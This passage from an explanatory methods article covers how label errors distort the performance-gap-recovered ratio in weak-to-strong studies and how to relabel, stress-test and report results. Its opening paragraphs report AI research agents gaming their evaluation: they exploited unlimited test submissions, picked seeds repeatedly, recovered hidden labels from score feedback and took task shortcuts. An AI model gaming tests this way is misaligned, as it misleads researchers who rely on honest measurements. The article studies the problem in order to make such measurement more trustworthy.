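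The agents never had direct access to the labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Wen and colleagues say this made the test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods instead of for a final, independent score. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds, used the best-scoring model to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Agents also recovered some hidden labels from the scoring feedback. Only a very strict limit on submissions, such as ten in hundreds of hours, suppressed this behavior. Under any practical limit, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

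The answer key for this test is also imperfect. The test included questions from the same sources as the training data, along with some from RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Land and Bikel found suspect labels for almost a third of RM-Bench's hard chat questions, so a method could score well by agreeing with the key's mistakes.

Still, luck on a noisy key probably doesn't explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. That rise is about three quarters of the gap between the two models, which Wen and colleagues chose partly because the gap was substantial, so it is far more than the point or two in the example above. Several quite different methods also did well, with PGRs of 0.93, 0.78, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.62. Repeated seed-picking and recovered labels could add more than simple luck, but Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says that the researchers detected and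 disqualified entries that gamed the setup.

The better evidence comes from tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop their methods. The researchers applied two of the methods to checking mathematical solutions and code. They allowed themselves to tune settings such as the learning rate, but not to change the methods.

| | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
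| Agents' second method | not given | 0.75 | below 0 |

The best human-tuned methods got only about 0.2 on most of these tests, so the best method's 0.94 on mathematics is strong evidence that it isn't just a lucky fit to the chat labels. On code it recovered half as much, though Anthropic points out this was still double the human result. The second method made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at code than at mathematics. An average over the three tasks would hide the difference between mathematics and code, and would also depend on how wide each performance gap was.

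Wen and colleagues didn't let the agents develop methods on mathematics or code in the main experiment because the agents could take shortcuts on these tasks. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. Others ran the code to check it. Some of these shortcuts also succeeded on test questions from a different source or difficulty level, so a high PGR on such questions doesn't rule them out. Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent shortcuts, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level, but they didn't predict the ones the agents found. They recommend developing methods on several datasets at once and then testing them on entirely new ones.

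The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain of half a point was within the noise, is the weakest result. The technical report describes the method tested as the one with a PGR of 0.78 on the original test, whereas Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective. Either way, it was a single idea with a simple scoring procedure, so the trial provides little evidence about the other methods. Anthropic still takes the result as a sign that the agents tend to exploit features of the models and datasets they work with.

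In Chen and colleagues' later study of automated researchers, Anthropic separated the benchmarks that the agents try to improve from others held back for checking. The first group comes from different sources, so an agent can't succeed by overfitting just one benchmark. A lucky fit to any single answer key therefore helps much less, though errors that all the benchmarks share would still affect the results.

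## How can a study report a number that can be trusted?

The easiest way to make PGR more reliable is to relabel only the items on which the three systems disagree, because no other items affect the ratio. Researchers who can't do this can still calculate how few wrong labels would change their result, and report that number with the three raw scores. When the baseline gap is small, the gain in points is usually a safer headline figure than the ratio.

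### Relabel the items that separate the systems

If two systems give the same answer to an item, that item adds nothing to the difference between their scores, whatever its reference label is. So only items on which the three systems don't all agree can affect PGR.

In the small-gap example, the weak baseline, student and ceiling score 86%, 88% and 90% on 1,000 true-or-false items. The student disagrees with the weak baseline on 80 items, and the ceiling disagrees with it on 120. Both groups include the same 60 items, so there are 80 + 120 − 60 = 140 items to relabel. Errors in the other 860 labels can't change PGR. The table shows one set of counts that fits these figures.

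| Systems that match the key | Items |
|---|---|
| All three | 810 |
| None | 50 |
| Student and ceiling | 40 |
| Weak baseline only | 20 |
| Ceiling only | 40 |
| Weak baseline and student | 20 |
| Student only | 10 |
| Weak baseline and ceiling | 10 |

The 140 items are those in the last six rows. On a test with more than two possible answers, the systems can all be wrong but give different answers, and those items need relabeling too.

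The same idea is standard in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, explain that labels on the examples where two classifiers disagree are enough to find the difference in their accuracy but not the accuracy of either one. To estimate each classifier's accuracy, they also label a random sample of the examples on which the classifiers agree. The classifiers all give the same answers on these examples, so estimating one classifier's accuracy there is enough.

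For the small-gap example, relabeling 100 of the 860 agreed items would give the three raw scores with a standard error of about 2 points. The error is the same for all three systems, so it cancels in PGR. With the other 140 items, the total is 240 new labels instead of 1,000. If the study fixes its ceiling at 100%, though, the gap is 100% − w, which depends on every item, so the shortcut no longer works.

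In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) used a similar shortcut to relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They kept the original label wherever all the models in a chosen set agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for human raters. The new labels changed the differences between models. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with about 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

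A change like this can move PGR. Suppose a weak baseline is 10 points below the level where the trend changes, the student is at that level, and the ceiling is 10 points above it. PGR is 0.5 on the old labels and 8.6/13.7, or 0.63, on the new ones. (The positions are invented, and the slopes are averages over many models.)

Relabeling has errors of its own. Beyer and colleagues' raters could only accept or reject labels that models had proposed. In the later relabeling that Guo used as the main reference, people marked every noticeable object from scratch. The two relabelings agree on only 86% of the images about whether the original label is right.

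If the systems disagree on thousands of items, researchers may want to check the most suspicious ones first. Land and Bikel compared several ways of ranking items by how likely the key is to be wrong. Among the top 200 items ranked by their own method, the key was wrong in 95%. Ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did almost as well, at 91.5%, while counting all 114 models equally gave 73.5%. These percentages are approximate because an AI model judged which labels were wrong. Such a ranking should only decide which items to check first, because it finds errors that lower strong models' scores before errors that strong models also make.

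### Checking only the ceiling's failures

When a study rechecks only the items where the ceiling was marked wrong, and corrects the key where the ceiling was right, each correction raises the ceiling's score, but the errors that the ceiling shares with the key stay in place, as in the audits described earlier.

Suppose 5% of the labels in the small-gap example are wrong at random. The observed gap is then 3.6 points instead of the true 4. The ceiling appears to fail 140 items, but 45 of these are errors in the key. After researchers correct those 45, the only wrong labels left are the five that match the ceiling's wrong answers. The ceiling now scores 90.5% and the weak baseline about 86.1%, so the measured gap is 4.4 points, which is too wide.

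The result is worse if the ceiling has learned the key's mistakes. In the earlier example where the ceiling repeats four-fifths of those mistakes, the observed gap is 7 points and the true gap is 4. The check corrects 10 labels but leaves the 40 wrong labels that favor the ceiling. If the weak baseline is right on half of the corrected items, the observed gap grows to 8 points.

On the ImageNet portion of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark, Guo found that the best model scored 62.5% with the original labels and 70.5% when newly found labels were accepted as well. But this lenient scoring still gave credit for matching wrong original labels. When Guo accepted only the new labels, on the 87% of images where that was possible, the model's score rose from 64.3% to just 65.3%, because 26% of its former errors became correct and 13% of its former successes became errors. Nearly all of the apparent 8-point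 improvement came from counting only the corrections that raised the score.

Medical researchers call a related practice discrepant resolution. They compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect reference, recheck only the patients on whom the two disagree, and revise the results. The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, advises against using the revised results because the test and the reference can agree and both be wrong. It says researchers must also recheck at least some of the patients on whom the two agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, likewise reports that the practice is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

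Relabeling by disagreement avoids this problem because it selects items on which the systems give different answers, regardless of the key. Checking every item that at least one of the three systems missed also works. Two systems with different answers can't both match the key, so this check includes every item on which they disagree. In the small-gap example, it also includes the 50 items that all three missed.

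*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports a small check of this kind, a review of 46 records on which o3-mini, GPT-4o or both disagreed with human annotators. The annotators were wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 disagreements and 13 of GPT-4o's 31. The researchers say they didn't look for errors where the models and the annotators agreed. Such errors would change each model's accuracy but not the difference between them, provided the review covered every item on which either model disagreed with the annotators.

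### Who should relabel?

The people who relabel must not know which system gave which answer. If they know that an answer came from the ceiling model, they are likely to trust it when the question is unclear. Each item they wrongly decide in the ceiling's favor adds a point to the ceiling and, if the weak baseline disagreed, takes a point from the baseline. For the same reason, they shouldn't know which answer the old key listed. If they need to see the candidate answers, the answers should appear in random order without their sources.

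The FDA also warns that a reference that includes the output of the test under evaluation tends to favor that test. Using one of the three systems to help decide the new labels would tend to favor that system in the same way. Another AI model is less obviously biased, but it may share the ceiling's mistakes or miss errors. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge images from another benchmark, ImageNet-A, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. By this rule, they found 7% of the wrong labels that a human annotator identified. On images from the main ImageNet set that classifiers had failed on, the same two models found 68%.

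Human annotators miss label errors too. Guo's annotator, who saw no model outputs, also labeled control images whose correct labels were already known, and missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels among them. Adding such controls is an easy way to find out how far to trust the new labels.

Some items will have no clear answer. The annotator marked 60 of 200 ImageNet-A images as unclear, so the share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how those 60 are counted. A PGR study can likewise calculate the ratio with the unclear items scored each way. Dropping them is simpler but makes the test easier. Northcutt and colleagues tried a stricter rule for their corrected labels, requiring all five raters to choose the same new label. This cut the set from 1,428 images to 468, but the models' ranking on it still differed significantly from the original ranking.

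### What a second label can reveal

If researchers have no access to anyone more reliable than the original labelers, they can still ask a second person of similar skill to label a random subset of the items independently. If both people make random, independent errors on 5% of a true-or-false test, they disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of the items. Researchers can reverse this calculation to estimate the error rate from the disagreement rate.

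Like the earlier conversion from kappa, this calculation underestimates the error rate when the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 5% of the items, and both are wrong on 3%. They then disagree on only 4%, and the calculation gives an error rate of 2%.

Having two people label the same items can reveal some item-dependent error. If they disagree on 25% of the items that separate the systems and 7% of the rest, the errors cluster on the items that matter for PGR. This pattern suggests bias but doesn't show its direction. To find the direction, researchers can calculate PGR separately with each person's labels. Random errors leave both ratios the same on average, so a clear difference means that at least one person's errors depend on the item. Matching ratios don't rule out bias, because both people may make the same errors.

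A random subset is usually too small for this comparison. If 200 of the 1,000 items in the small-gap example get a second label, only about 28 of them separate the systems, and the standard error of the gap is 2.4 points. It's better to give a second label to all 140 items that separate the systems, plus a random sample of the others.

Medical researchers also use repeated readings to correct accuracy estimates. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* derives a correction for tests that depend on experts' unreliable interpretations. The correction uses kappa, the agreement measure described earlier, preferably calculated from several experts' readings of the same data. Without it, the estimated accuracy is too low. Double labels help correct PGR in this way mainly when the ceiling is fixed at 100%, because the correction then requires an estimate of η, which they provide.

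### A quick stress test

Without relabeling anything, a study can calculate how much a few wrong labels could change the gap between the weak baseline and the ceiling. When the two disagree on a true-or-false item, correcting a wrong label moves credit for that item from one to the other, so the gap changes by two items. Ten wrong labels in 1,000 items can therefore change a gap of 4 percentage points by up to 2 points, to anywhere between 2 and 6.

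Ten wrong labels can move PGR even further. In the small-gap example, the student leads the weak baseline by 20 items and the ceiling leads it by 40, so PGR is 0.5. If all ten errors are on items where only the ceiling matches the key, the ceiling's true lead is 20 items and the true PGR is 20/20, or 1. If they are all on items where the student and the ceiling match the key but the weak baseline doesn't, the student's true lead is zero and so is the true PGR. So with 1% of the labels wrong, the true PGR could be anywhere from 0 to 1. With scores of 70%, 80% and 90%, the same ten errors could only move it to between 0.4 and 0.6.

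In general, if K labels out of n are wrong, the largest possible change in PGR is

2K / (nG)

as long as the result stays between 0 and 1. Here G is the observed gap as a fraction, such as 0.04. Setting this equal to PGR shows how many wrong labels could erase the student's gain: half the number of items by which it leads.

This is a worst case rather than an estimate. If 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong at random, only about seven of them fall on items where the systems differ, and some of those errors offset each other. If a result holds even in the worst case, it holds regardless of how the errors arose.

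Some published results would fail this test. In Guo and Yang's GSM8K experiment, the ceiling was about 13 questions above the weak model's score, out of 1,319, so seven wrong labels could be enough to reverse their order. Vendrow and colleagues found errors in about 5% of the GSM8K questions they checked. At that rate, 1,319 questions would include about 66 with errors, although most of the errors they found were badly written questions rather than wrong answers.

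### What to report

A reader needs five things to judge a PGR:

1. The three raw scores. With these, readers can see how many points a high PGR represents and recalculate the ratio for a different ceiling.
2. The baseline gap, with a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the ratio has little meaning.
3. A Fieller interval for PGR, which accounts for uncertainty in the gap, even if the interval is unbounded.
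4. The smallest gap for which the study reports a ratio, fixed before anyone sees the results. Otherwise researchers can choose a cutoff that removes inconvenient tasks.
5. The source of the ceiling. Readers need to know whether it is measured or assumed, and whether it learned from labels by the same annotators who wrote the key.

Cui and colleagues do the first of these well by printing accuracy next to PGR, which lets readers see how wide each gap is.

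For studies of diagnostic tests, the FDA recommends reporting fractions such as 490/500 as well as percentages, a table that cross-classifies the results of the test and the reference, and a full count of the samples the researchers left out. The equivalent for PGR is the table of eight counts above. For a true-or-false test, those counts are enough to calculate the scores, the disagreement rates and both intervals, and to run the stress test.

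The following two sentences could be a full report for the small-gap example. The weak baseline, student and ceiling answered 860, 880 and 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and the ceiling was the student model trained on the dataset's own labels. The gap was 4.0 points (95% interval 1.9 to 6.1) and PGR was 0.50 (95% Fieller interval 0.09 to 0.91).

### How large should the minimum gap be?

The rule of 4 standard errors from medical statistics is a reasonable starting point. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) calculated PGR only for tasks on which the strong model led by at least 4 standard errors.

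Requiring the gap to exceed a set number of standard errors protects against chance but not against errors in the key. With 100,000 items, a gap of half a point could easily meet that requirement, yet 250 wrong labels could account for all of it. The study should also compare the gap with the key error rate, η. On a true-or-false test, key errors can't change the gap by more than 2η, so if the observed gap is wider than that, the ceiling really is better than the weak baseline. With η = 5%, the gap would have to be more than 10 points. This threshold is strict, and a study with evidence that its key errors are mostly random could accept a smaller gap.

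Any minimum gap has the same drawback as EleutherAI's exclusions, because it can leave out the tasks on which weak supervision works best. It also removes tasks with noisy reference labels, since random errors shrink the gap, and keeps tasks on which the ceiling model has learned the annotators' habitual errors, since those errors widen it.

The rule also favors tasks whose measured gap is too wide by chance. If the true gap is exactly 4 standard errors, about half of all tests will miss the cutoff, and the gap in those that pass will be about 20% too wide on average. PGR may still be about right if the student's gain is too large in the same proportion, as it would be in the small-gap example, but that depends on how often the systems disagree. Choosing tasks with one half of the items and calculating PGR with the other half removes this bias but makes the estimates noisier. Either way,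 the study should list the raw scores for the tasks it left out. It can also pool the gains and gaps of all tasks into one ratio, which reduces the need to drop tasks.

### Alternatives to the ratio

The simplest alternative is the gain in points, s − w. It requires no ceiling and doesn't become unstable when the gap is small. On true-or-false items, random key errors shrink the gain to 1 − 2η times its true value, but this bias is small and predictable, and it never changes the gain's sign.

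Dong and colleagues use an outperforming ratio alongside PGR. It compares the student with the same strong model trained directly on the small labeled set that trained the weak teacher:

outperforming ratio = error of the directly trained model / error of the student

An outperforming ratio above 1 means that weak-to-strong training makes better use of the labels, while a ratio below 1 means that the researchers would do better to skip the weak teacher. PGR doesn't show whether the weak teacher is worth using, and unlike the outperforming ratio, it requires a ceiling.

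Noise in the test labels adds the same amount to both squared errors, which pulls their plain ratio towards 1. The better method still looks better, but by less.

Noise in the test labels may affect Dong and colleagues' age-estimation experiment. If the noise is random, researchers can correct for it by collecting two independent labels for each test item. Half the average squared difference between the labels estimates the noise, which researchers can then subtract from both errors. Noise in the training labels has a different effect, and both PGR and the outperforming ratio rose when Dong and colleagues deliberately added some.

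Oversight studies can use the agent score difference, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes as a replacement for judge accuracy. The paper notes that a judge who believes everything an AI says will be very accurate if the AI is usually honest, even with no oversight. In its test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. A PGR calculated from judge accuracy would reward this blind trust.

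Their measure instead compares what the AI gains by arguing for the true answer with what it gains by arguing for the false one:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. If the judge believes every argument, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

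The agent score difference still needs an answer key. If the key is wrong on a two-answer question, the true and false answers swap and the question's score changes sign. Random errors therefore shrink the average by a factor of 1 − 2η, just as they shrink the gain in points. The logarithm also lets a few questions on which the judge was very confident dominate the average. For practical use, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false), so no single question can count for more than 2 points either way. Debate came out best in their experiment, but the test had only one judge model and 100 questions, so five wrong labels would be 5% of it.

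The table shows how random errors in a two-answer key affect each measure. The outperforming ratio here uses error rates of 10% and 5% instead of squared errors.

| Measure | Clean key | 5% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR, from scores of 70%, 80% and 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gain in points, from the same scores | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Outperforming ratio | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Agent score difference | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

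PGR is the only one of the four measures that random errors leave unchanged on average, so it is the better choice for comparing tasks whose keys differ in quality. It is also the natural measure of what share of a model's ability weak supervision brings out. Both uses require a measured ceiling and a wide gap. For comparing two methods on a single task, PGR gives the same ranking as the difference in points, which is easier to interpret.
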